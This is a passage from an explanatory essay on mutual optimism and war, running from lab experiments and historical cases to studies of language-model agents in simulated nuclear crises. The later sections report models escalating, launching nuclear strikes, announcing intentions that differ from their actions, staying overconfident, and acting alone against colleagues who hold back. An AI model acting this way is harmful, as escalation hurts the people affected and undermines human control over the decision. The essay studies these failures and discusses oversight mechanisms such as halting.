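Nearly every student fought above some level of strength and retreated below it, and over 97% of the decisions fit such a cutoff. The table compares the median cutoff with two benchmarks. The first is the cutoff of a naive player, who ignores what a retreat reveals and fights whenever fighting a random opponent would be worthwhile on average. The second is the best reply, the cutoff that would have earned the most against the other students' actual choices.

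| When the student chose | Compromise payoff | Naive cutoff | Median cutoff | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the opponent | 40 | 39 | 37.5 | 17 |
| At the same time as the opponent | 50 | 50 | 45.5 | 26 |
| First | 40 | 39 | 42.5 | 15 |
| First | 50 | 50 | 42 | 18 |
| Second, after seeing a retreat | 40 | 39 | 36 | 18 |
| Second, after seeing a retreat | 50 | 50 | 38 | 26 |

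In five of the six rows, the median is closer to the naive cutoff than to the best reply, and in the other it is halfway between them. About a fifth of the individual cutoffs were within 5 points of the best reply, while 73% were at least 5 points too high. Most students were therefore too timid, which produced more peace than the theory allows.

Experience did little to correct it. In four of six comparisons, students fought more in the last ten rounds of a version than in the first ten, and in the other two, less.

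Seeing the opponent retreat seems to have helped students reason a little better. A student's choice matters only if the opponent retreats, so students who chose first or at the same time as the opponent should have imagined a retreat and reasoned like those who had seen one. But students who had seen a retreat were somewhat more willing to fight, though the difference is only marginally significant after controlling for the strengths students happened to receive.

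### How much of the inference did they make?

Carrillo and Palfrey compared several explanations, including random mistakes and a limited number of steps of reasoning. A combination of random mistakes and cursed equilibrium fit best. In cursed equilibrium, people know how often their opponents retreat but underestimate how closely a retreat is linked to weakness.

Write α for the degree of neglect, where 0 means a full inference and 1 means none. Let M be the compromise payoff on a scale where losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, and let s be the cutoff as a fraction of the range of strengths. A player exactly at the cutoff would beat any opponent who retreats, so a full inference puts her chance of winning at 1. Her naive estimate is s. If she gives the naive estimate a weight of α, she is indifferent between fighting and retreating when

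αs + (1 − α) = M, or s = 1 − (1 − M)/α.

With M at 0.5 and complete neglect, the cutoff is 0.5. Carrillo and Palfrey estimate α at 0.85 from all the sessions together, which lowers the cutoff to 0.41. By that estimate, the students made much less than half the inference. If they had made half or more (α of 0.5 or less), the cutoff would have been zero and everyone would have fought.

Neglect never raises the cutoff above the naive one, so it can't explain why many students with strengths above that level retreated. The model also needs random mistakes to explain this.

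Generosity is a less promising explanation. The standard models of fairness and altruism that Carrillo and Palfrey considered imply that everyone should always fight or always retreat. Students who wanted to return a favour would have fought less after seeing a retreat, but students actually fought more. When compromise paid only 40, a student who always retreated also gave up money for almost no gain in fairness. Constant fighting would have paid everyone 50 on average, and luck would have largely evened out over 40 rounds.

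The experiment is a good test of whether people learn from restraint, but it was not designed to test whether mutual optimism causes fights, since one player could always start a fight alone. If everyone used a cutoff of 0.41 when compromise gave each player 50 points, 83% of pairs would fight. That 83% is made up of 25% in which both players would be naively optimistic, 50% in which only one would be, and 8% in which neither would be. The fights also destroyed nothing, whereas war leaves less to share than peace does. The two players shared 100 points if they fought, and either 100 or 80 if they compromised.

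*Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021), which reports a later experiment, suggests that people can make such inferences under easier conditions. Only one player had private information, so the game could not unravel from both sides as the compromise game does. Subjects behaved very differently when they faced an informed player than when neither player was informed. More of them took account of the other player's information when the researchers removed uncertainty about how that player would act. They also responded more strongly when selection worked against them than when it worked in their favour. If the same is true in a crisis, leaders may be quicker to become cautious when an opponent wants to fight than to become bold when an opponent holds back.

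### The same neglect can favour war

The students' neglect made them more peaceful, but Serena's *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* describes a case where a similar mistake makes war more attractive. In the example with rich and poor countries, a country overlooked that a richer rival offered a larger prize but was also harder to beat. Serena calls such a country informationally naive, and one that connects the two informationally sophisticated.

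Let p be the country's chance of winning and f the value of what it would win, both of which depend on the rival's type. A sophisticated country averages the product of the two, while a naive country multiplies their averages. The naive country therefore overestimates the value of war by

E[p] × E[f] − E[p × f].

This is positive whenever stronger rivals are harder to beat and more rewarding to defeat, because large prizes then come with poor odds. Serena proves that under these conditions naivety raises the value every type places on war.

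Neglect can also be partial. In the earlier example, a rich country valued peace at 100, and war at 91.5 if it was sophisticated or 101.5 if it was naive. Its estimate of war's value rises in proportion to its degree of neglect, so it prefers war only if its neglect is above 85%. Carrillo and Palfrey's estimate of neglect among their students is also 85%, but this is a coincidence, and we can't infer from it how governments reason.

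This kind of optimism arises only when the prize's value depends on the rival's type. If two countries dispute a fixed piece of territory, as they do in Fearon's model and in most of the examples that followed, f is constant and the naive country makes no error. Because Serena's model also leaves out who can start a war and what each side may do to prevent it, the result holds whether or not war needs mutual consent, but it cannot be used to predict when wars will occur.

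Direct evidence about leaders is scarce, and Serena knows of none showing that they systematically overestimate their chances of victory. The case for naivety comes mostly from other high-stakes settings. For example, some new businesses fail because their founders didn't consider that only fairly skilled competitors would enter the same market.

### Secret alliances

Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub looked for optimism among states by studying alliances that at least one government had kept secret. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they combined records of states' material capabilities, their alliances and the start of militarised disputes. For each pair of states, they estimated how likely each would have thought it was to win. A state counts its own secret allies in full but can only guess at its opponent's.

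For example, suppose A and B each have a visible strength of 50, and each allows for 10 units of hidden help on the other side. A also has a secret ally with a strength of 40. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, A puts its chance at 90/150, or 0.60. B puts its own at 50/110, or about 0.45, so the two estimates add up to 1.05. Without the secret ally, each side would have estimated about 0.45, for a sum of 0.91.

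Bas and Schub found that mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%. An increase in the sum of the two estimates from 0.8 to 1.3 raised it from 2.6% to 3.1%. The factors held constant in both results included the two states' relative power, their distance from each other, their types of government and any alliance between them. The true effect could be larger because some secret alliances may never have come to light.

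Bas and Schub use "mutual optimism" to mean a disagreement about who would win, which can arise when only one side wants to fight. In the example, A would rather fight than accept an even split as long as war costs it less than 0.10. B gives itself less than an even chance and prefers the split. Fey and Ramsay accept that one optimistic side is enough to create a risk of war, so they too would expect secret alliances to lead to conflict. The measure also describes what each government would have believed before its opponent acted, so it cannot show whether B's government revised its estimate when A proved surprisingly willing to fight.

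The political scientist David Lindsey also objects that governments do not acquire secret allies at random. A government may seek one because it already plans to attack, in which case the plan explains both the alliance and the conflict. He adds that the results cannot distinguish rational from irrational optimism.

Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis of 1908 and 1909. Serbia counted on Russian support against Austria-Hungary and, in their account, did not know that Austria-Hungary had a secret alliance with Germany. The crisis ended without a war, although Chicago Policy Review mistakenly reports that Serbia started one. It is therefore an example of how hidden allies can worsen a dispute. Most recorded militarised disputes also stop at threats, shows of force or minor clashes.

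### Admirals who could sail away

Lindsey avoided the problem of measuring beliefs by studying the results of British naval battles between 1650 and 1833, when a fleet that did not want to fight could usually try to sail away. Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019) reprints his summary of the findings.

An admiral lost little by declining battle, because the stretch of sea he left was seldom worth anything. Navies generally accepted such decisions. In 1745, Captain Savage Mostyn faced a court martial for refusing to take on two French ships alone, and the court praised him as an experienced officer who had done his duty. But officers did not always have this choice. In 1690, the Earl of Torrington, with 56 ships, met a French fleet of 75 off Beachy Head. His council of war agreed unanimously to withdraw, but the Queen ordered him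 to fight, and he suffered a crushing defeat.

However, a fleeing fleet could be caught. In Lindsey's model, a battle is certain if both admirals want one and impossible if neither does. If only one wants it, his fleet chases the other, and either may win the chase. Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem does not apply, because an admiral who prefers peace cannot be sure of getting it.

Suppose an admiral's fleet would win a chase with probability w, whether it is pursuing or escaping. If the enemy wants to fight, fleeing lowers the chance of a battle from 1 to 1 − w. If the enemy flees, pursuing raises the chance from 0 to w. His choice changes the chance of battle by w in either case. Unlike the players in the earlier games, he must give equal weight to opponents who want to fight and opponents who flee, so he should use his naive estimate.

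Fully rational admirals can fight because both are optimistic, and the second admiral's optimism matters because it makes a possible battle certain. But the model cannot show whether admirals drew inferences from their enemies' behaviour, because an admiral who never considered what that behaviour implied would have made the same choices.

Lindsey predicts that public information should indicate who wins when only one side could choose to fight, but not when both sides chose to. Suppose everyone expects one fleet to have a strength of 60 and the other 40, but each admiral knows his own fleet's true strength. Ignoring the costs of battle and retreat, the first admiral fights if his strength is above 40, and the second if his is above 60. Lindsey's assumptions imply an exponential distribution, in which a fleet known to exceed some level has an average strength of that level plus its original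 expected strength. When they choose to fight, the first fleet therefore averages 40 + 60 and the second 60 + 40. Both average 100, so the first fleet's apparent advantage disappears.

Lindsey found 92 battles in which each side had at least four ships. Both sides chose to fight in 34 of them, and 20 followed a chase. In the other 38, a fleet was trapped, was guarding a convoy or had orders to fight whatever the odds. In these 38 battles and the 20 chases, a side whose share of the guns was 10 percentage points higher took or sank about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's ships. In the 34 battles that both sides chose, visible strength was a much poorer guide to the result, as Lindsey had predicted.

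The same measure of strength worked well in the other battles, so it is unlikely that he simply measured strength badly. But a simpler explanation might account for part of the contrast. If admirals had no private information and fled when heavily outgunned, most of the battles that both sides chose would have been between fleets of similar size, and differences in the number of guns could then explain little about who won.

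These admirals could also usually sail away without conceding anything to the enemy, whereas a government that backs down in a crisis may have to surrender territory or abandon an ally.

### What does 1914 show?

Debs applies mutual optimism to the July Crisis of 1914. He answers the no-trade objection by arguing that an enemy's eagerness to fight may reflect resolve rather than good military information.

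A simple example shows how much difference this can make. Each country receives a good or a bad report on its forces, with equal probability. A country with a good report beats one with a bad report 80% of the time, and countries with the same report have even odds. Some countries are so resolved that they attack whatever their report, and the rest attack only if it is good. For a country that has a good report and sees its opponent preparing to attack, the odds are:

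| Share of countries that attack whatever their report | Chance that an attacker has a good report | Chance of beating that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| Half | 67% | 0.60 |
| Three-quarters | 57% | 0.63 |

The naive estimate of the chance of winning is 0.65. If half of all countries are highly resolved, a country keeps most of its optimism after learning that the enemy wants to fight. Two countries with good reports would each put their chance of winning at 0.60, and both would prefer war to an even split if their losses from fighting were less than 0.10 of the value in dispute.

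This does not overturn the 2007 theorem. When half of all countries are resolved, a country with a bad report has only a 0.30 chance of winning against an attacker. It would prefer war to an even split only if it valued fighting itself at more than 0.20, perhaps for the sake of honour. The theorem excludes such a country because it assumes that fighting always involves some loss. If war needs no consent, a resolved government may attack at poor odds for the more ordinary reason that the settlement offers it even less, and its opponent cannot stop it.

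That is close to Debs's account of Russia, whose officials doubted that they would win but still preferred war. They expected more from war than from peace, so they were optimistic if optimism means preferring war to the settlement. If it means confidence in victory, Russia and Germany were not mutually optimistic, and France and Germany are a better example.

The French and German celebrations at the news of Russian mobilisation are also ambiguous. Debs argues that decision-makers in both countries welcomed the news because it justified their own offensive plans. They might have been confident of winning, or relieved that they could blame someone else for a war they had decided to fight. Lindsey notes that after nearly a century of research, historians still disagree about whether Germany's leaders expected a quick and decisive victory in the west.

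German confidence on hearing of Russian mobilisation may also have come too late to cause the war, since Debs writes that mobilisation was certain to trigger one. If so, confidence could have contributed only earlier in the crisis, for instance by making Germany less willing to compromise. Slantchev and Tarar's explanation requires that a less confident Germany would have offered or accepted different terms. The 1914 model cannot show whether it would have, because, as Debs acknowledges in his later paper on unequal opponents, the model gives each side a single choice between two actions and does not explain how bargaining could break down.

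Even a badly wrong forecast may not show how leaders reasoned. Debs points out that before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most analysts shared Vladimir Putin's expectation of a quick victory, since Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities. Putin's forecast was thus a reasonable reading of the public evidence. But he and the analysts could also have made the same mistake, by giving too little weight to what Ukraine's determination to resist revealed about its chances.

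## What follows for AI agents that can escalate alone?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may influence the advice that leaders receive. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of simulated countries to see how they behave in a crisis. In most of these simulations, a model can start a war without its opponent's consent.

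### Simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model run eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies could send messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated early, even when the scenario began without conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7% of those chosen by a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

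When GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, launched a full nuclear attack, its stated reason was the threat from a rival that had acquired nuclear weapons. That is a motive for preventive war, which Fey and Ramsay treat as a separate explanation from mutual optimism, so optimism does not seem to have been the main reason for the attack.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 two-player games as leaders of nuclear-armed countries. Every turn, each model forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides chose at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements.

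At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95%), and the exception was between two copies of GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times, but only Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made an extreme choice and the simulation's random accidents escalated it to an all-out attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

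Payne also describes models that interpreted restraint as weakness. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of its games against other models. The same inference was dangerous in games with a deadline. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead and concluded from an empty nuclear threat that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

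This inference differs from the one in Fey and Ramsay's theorems. Claude drew a conclusion about resolve, not strength, since both sides saw an estimate of the military balance every turn of the simulation. Claude also relied on GPT-5.2's earlier actions, whereas in Fey and Ramsay's games each side reasons about a choice it has not yet seen. And the models did not always reach the idea unaided, since in one scenario they read in their instructions that backing down would look like weakness.

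The scoring rules probably encouraged escalation too. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation. A model could therefore gain by escalating against an opponent it expected to hold back, even if it knew exactly how strong both sides were. The small reward for standing firm in Slantchev and Tarar's model had the same effect, but here the reward could decide the game.

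League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less escalation than Payne did. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and avoided war, even when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. In the war models, such an instruction makes the existing settlement worth less to that side, which is enough to cause a war if that side can attack alone. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, so the results don't show which difference from Payne's design mattered.

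Jensen and colleagues tested eight models as advisers, with no opponent to respond. They used 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and most of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. When they asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts.

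That inconsistency means an opponent can learn little from an agent's choice, which might have gone the other way for no reason. Random restraint could therefore prevent the war in Fey and Ramsay's example without optimists, just as restraint from indifference could, but agents that hold back at random may also attack at random.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that such wargames can expose failures but cannot show that a system is safe to rely on. The wargames are also limited as evidence about mutual optimism, because none of them separates it from other motives for escalating.

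### A game that a single attack ends

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a much simpler game in which two copies of a model each choose between attacking and doing nothing. The game ends if either attacks. Otherwise it continues for up to ten periods, but the models do not know how many. From best to worst, the outcomes for each model are attacking an opponent that does nothing, peace, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing.

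Chupilkin ran 20 games for each model in each of four versions. The reported averages and differences imply these rates of war:

| Model | Basic game | With messages | With three players | With a known end after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
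| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 81% | 100% |

GPT-5 explained one attack by saying that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff. This motive is fear of being attacked, which does not require optimism about winning. The players have no secrets about their strength, so a player that does nothing reveals only its attitude to the game.

Chupilkin credits messages with helping the models build trust. But in the version with messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period, before players could read each other's messages. The basic game had 51 first-period wars. Most of the fall in wars therefore came before anyone had read a message, which suggests that the prospect of talking made the models more peaceful, regardless of what they later said.

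### Do both sides expect to win?

The clearest evidence of optimism on both sides comes from debates between models. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. After each of three speeches, they recorded each model's private estimate of its chance of winning. Since exactly one side wins, the two estimates should add up to 100%.

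| Version | Average confidence after the first speech | Average confidence after the last | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% | none |
| Two copies that see each other's stated confidence | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

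Human college debaters are also overconfident, with an average confidence of 65% in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite. The models stand out because they became more confident after reading the other side's arguments.

The last version comes close to the situation in Aumann's theorem. Two copies of a model that could see each other's confidence should have moved towards figures that added up to 100%, but they ended at an average of 74.2% each. These figures may have been bluffs, though, because the opponent could see them, and Prasad and Nguyen found that models' private reasoning sometimes did not match the number they gave.

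The debaters were overconfident, as in Blainey's version of the explanation. They had almost no private information, because each could read everything except the opponent's latest speech, so theirs was not the rational mutual optimism that Fey and Ramsay and their critics argue about. If two agents each put their chance of winning a war at 75.2%, both would prefer fighting to an even split as long as war cost each of them less than about 25% of the prize's value. At 57.1%, the figure for models that knew the odds were even, the limit would be about 7%.

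The debates also didn't let either side withdraw, so they cannot show whether a model would become less confident after learning that its opponent had chosen to compete.

Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports a test in which, before starting a computing task, models read it and estimated their chance of completing it. All of them overestimated their chances. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, was too high by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was too high by 38 to 41. A computing task has no opponent, so this is weaker evidence about conflict than the debates are.

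### Do models learn from an opponent's choice?

Auctions offer an indirect test, because avoiding the winner's curse requires a similar inference. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), copies of GPT-4o bid for an item worth the same to all of them, each with its own rough estimate of the value. The winners lost money on average in every version where they paid their own bid.

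*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) covers a closer case by examining whether models can work out an opponent's secret card from its moves in simplified poker. Its subtitle attributes the difficulty to "broken links between observations, beliefs, and actions". A model with this problem might understand what an opponent's restraint implied and still not act on it. Payne saw something similar when Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike. On the turn when Gemini lost to a full nuclear attack, it had forecast only another threat.

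None of these studies gives two models secret strengths and lets either one attack, so none tests what a model infers from its opponent's restraint. Chupilkin suggests adding private information about capabilities in future work. Carrillo and Palfrey's compromise game would be a suitable test, since naive and careful players use very different cutoffs in it. Researchers could then change the rules to require both players' consent for a fight, and see whether the same models became more cautious.

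Until someone runs such a test, what the war models imply for AI agents is a matter of inference.

### Better reasoning can mean more war

Overconfidence and ignoring what an opponent's choice reveals are both mistakes, but correcting them can have opposite effects. The table gives the chance of war for different kinds of agents in the earlier example, where each side's strength is a number between 0 and 1, the settlement is an even split and war costs each side 0.10. It leaves out equilibria in which everyone attacks.

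| Agents' estimates of their chances | Either can attack, and they ignore what restraint reveals | Either can attack, and they allow for it | Both must agree, and they ignore what consent reveals | Both must agree, and they allow for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 19% | 36% | 1% | none |
| 5 percentage points too high | 51% | 84% | 9% | none |

Overestimating its chance of winning by 5 percentage points affects an agent's decision as much as lowering the cost of war by 0.05. Correcting the overestimate reduces the chance of war in every column where that chance is above zero. Teaching agents to learn from each other's choices prevents war if both must agree to fight, but makes it much more likely if either can attack alone. A developer who taught agents this without correcting the overestimate could raise the chance of war from 51% to 84%.

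Better reasoning can also lead to less war. In Fey and Ramsay's technology example, armed and shielded countries would both attack if they ignored what the other side's restraint reveals, and war would occur in eight of the nine pairs. Careful reasoning persuades the shielded countries to wait, so war occurs in only five. So whether better reasoning leads to more or less war depends on what the agents are keeping secret.

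### Halting, disclosing and conceding

A human veto would not restore the conditions of the 2007 theorem. A government that can stop its own agent cannot stop its opponent's, so either side could still start a war alone. To change that, the two governments would need a mechanism that let either of them halt both agents.

Such a mechanism would keep the peace, but it would let the side that liked the existing terms stall forever. In Slantchev and Tarar's hot-line example, B has 20% of the prize and could demand 25% if it were free to attack. A permanent halt removes any reason for A to concede the difference. B would then have good reason not to join, or to look for a way around the mechanism.

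A temporary halt is a possible compromise. Suppose A can block an attack for five periods, after which B may fight, and each period again counts for 90% as much as the one before. B's threat is now worth less because B has to wait, but it still has some value. Instead of 25%, B can insist on

20% + 5% × 0.9⁵, or about 23%.

The pause gives both governments time to check what their agents are doing, at a fairly small cost to B's bargaining position.

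Disclosure also requires care, because when terms are fixed, informing one side about the other can cause a war that mutual ignorance would have avoided. For AI agents, the risk depends on what leaks. Someone who copies a rival's model can learn how it would respond to any given report, but not which reports it has received. That response plan is something each side can already anticipate in equilibrium. Someone who steals the agent's records learns its type, and in the technology example, that kind of disclosure increased the number of warring pairs from five to seven. Inspections should therefore cover both sides, with terms that can change in response to what the inspectors find.

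Adjustable terms are useful only if agents are willing to adjust them, and Payne's models never made a concession. Even willing agents face the limit that Fey and Ramsay found for all negotiating procedures, and overconfidence makes that limit stricter. In the earlier example of strong and weak sides, an even split was barely enough to keep the peace when war cost each side 0.15. If a strong agent overestimated its chances by 7.1 points, as models did on average after being told that their odds were even, it would insist on at least 0.571. Two such agents would need 1.142 between them, which is more than the whole, so no procedure could satisfy both. Peace would be possible only if war cost each side at least 0.221.

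### Two copies of one model

If two governments used the same model, their agents would come closer to having a common prior than two human leaders do. They could still have different private information, because each would receive its own government's intelligence reports.

Copies may also find it easier to anticipate each other, because an agent that knows it faces a copy can ask what it would do itself after a good or bad report. That makes the opponent's restraint easier to interpret, which prevents war when both sides must agree to fight but may encourage it when either side can start one alone.

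Existing models do not fit this picture very well. In Chupilkin's basic game, the two copies received the same instructions and had no secrets, yet in 25 of the 80 games one attacked while the other did nothing. Models generate text partly at random, which is enough to make identical copies act differently.

How a copy behaves can also depend on which country it represents. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) told models that an enemy was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians and that the only way to prevent it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States, but never struck the United States when it led China. A government that expected the other side's copy of Sonnet 5.5 to act like its own would have been wrong. Fitoussi did not find this bias in a related model, Opus 5.5.

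### Agents with shared aims

So far the agents have been rivals, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all care only about the common good, and any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on its own judgement, the group will take the step too often, because only one member has to overestimate its value. They call this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, which works the same way. The winning bidder in an auction, like the member who acts, is the one most likely to have overestimated the value.

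Suppose five AI agents work for the same government, and any of them can shut down a foreign network that might be preparing an attack. Shutting it down is equally likely to help or to harm, with a value of +1 or −1. Each agent gets its own report on which it is, and each report is right 80% of the time. When the step would be harmful, a single agent acts wrongly 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is

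1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

If an agent's report is favourable, that report alone implies an 80% chance that the step would help. But the agent's choice matters only if the other four hold back, and if they follow their reports, they all hold back only when all four reports are unfavourable. Four unfavourable reports and one favourable one put the odds at 64 to 1 against the step helping, so the agent should hold back too.

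It would not help for every agent to hold back regardless, because their restraint would then reveal nothing and a favourable report would again be a good reason to act. If the agents cannot communicate and all follow the same rule, the balance is for each to act on a favourable report about 44% of the time. Other rules do better:

| Rule | Chance of taking a harmful step | Chance of taking a helpful step | Average gain |
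|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent acts on a favourable report | 67% | nearly 100% | 0.16 |
| Each acts on a favourable report 44% of the time | 37% | 89% | 0.26 |
| One agent decides for all | 20% | 80% | 0.30 |
| The majority decides | 6% | 94% | 0.44 |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 33% | 0.16 |

Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, members of such a group should be less ready to act alone. A majority vote is the best way to do this here because it uses all five reports. Requiring everyone's consent prevents nearly all harmful steps, but it blocks two-thirds of the helpful ones, and on average it gains no more than letting any member act alone.

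Among these agents, a step that is bad for one is bad for all, so the others' restraint gives each agent a reason to hold back. Rivals can draw the opposite conclusion, because one side's prospects in war are largely the reverse of the other's. If an opponent holds back because it expects to lose, that is a reason to attack.

Real rivals usually have some interests in common. Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, lose contact with their satellites, and neither knows whether the cause is an attack or a solar storm. B may do nothing because it has evidence of a storm, in which case A should hold back too. But B may also do nothing because its forces are weak. A would need to know what B had seen to tell which.

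An agent's training could influence which explanation of restraint it favours. An agent that has mostly worked with others that share its aims might learn to find restraint reassuring and be slow to attack a rival, as the students in Carrillo and Palfrey's experiment were. One that has mostly played competitive games might learn to see restraint as an opportunity, and act alone when its colleagues had good reasons to wait. No one has tested whether habits learned in one setting carry over to the other.
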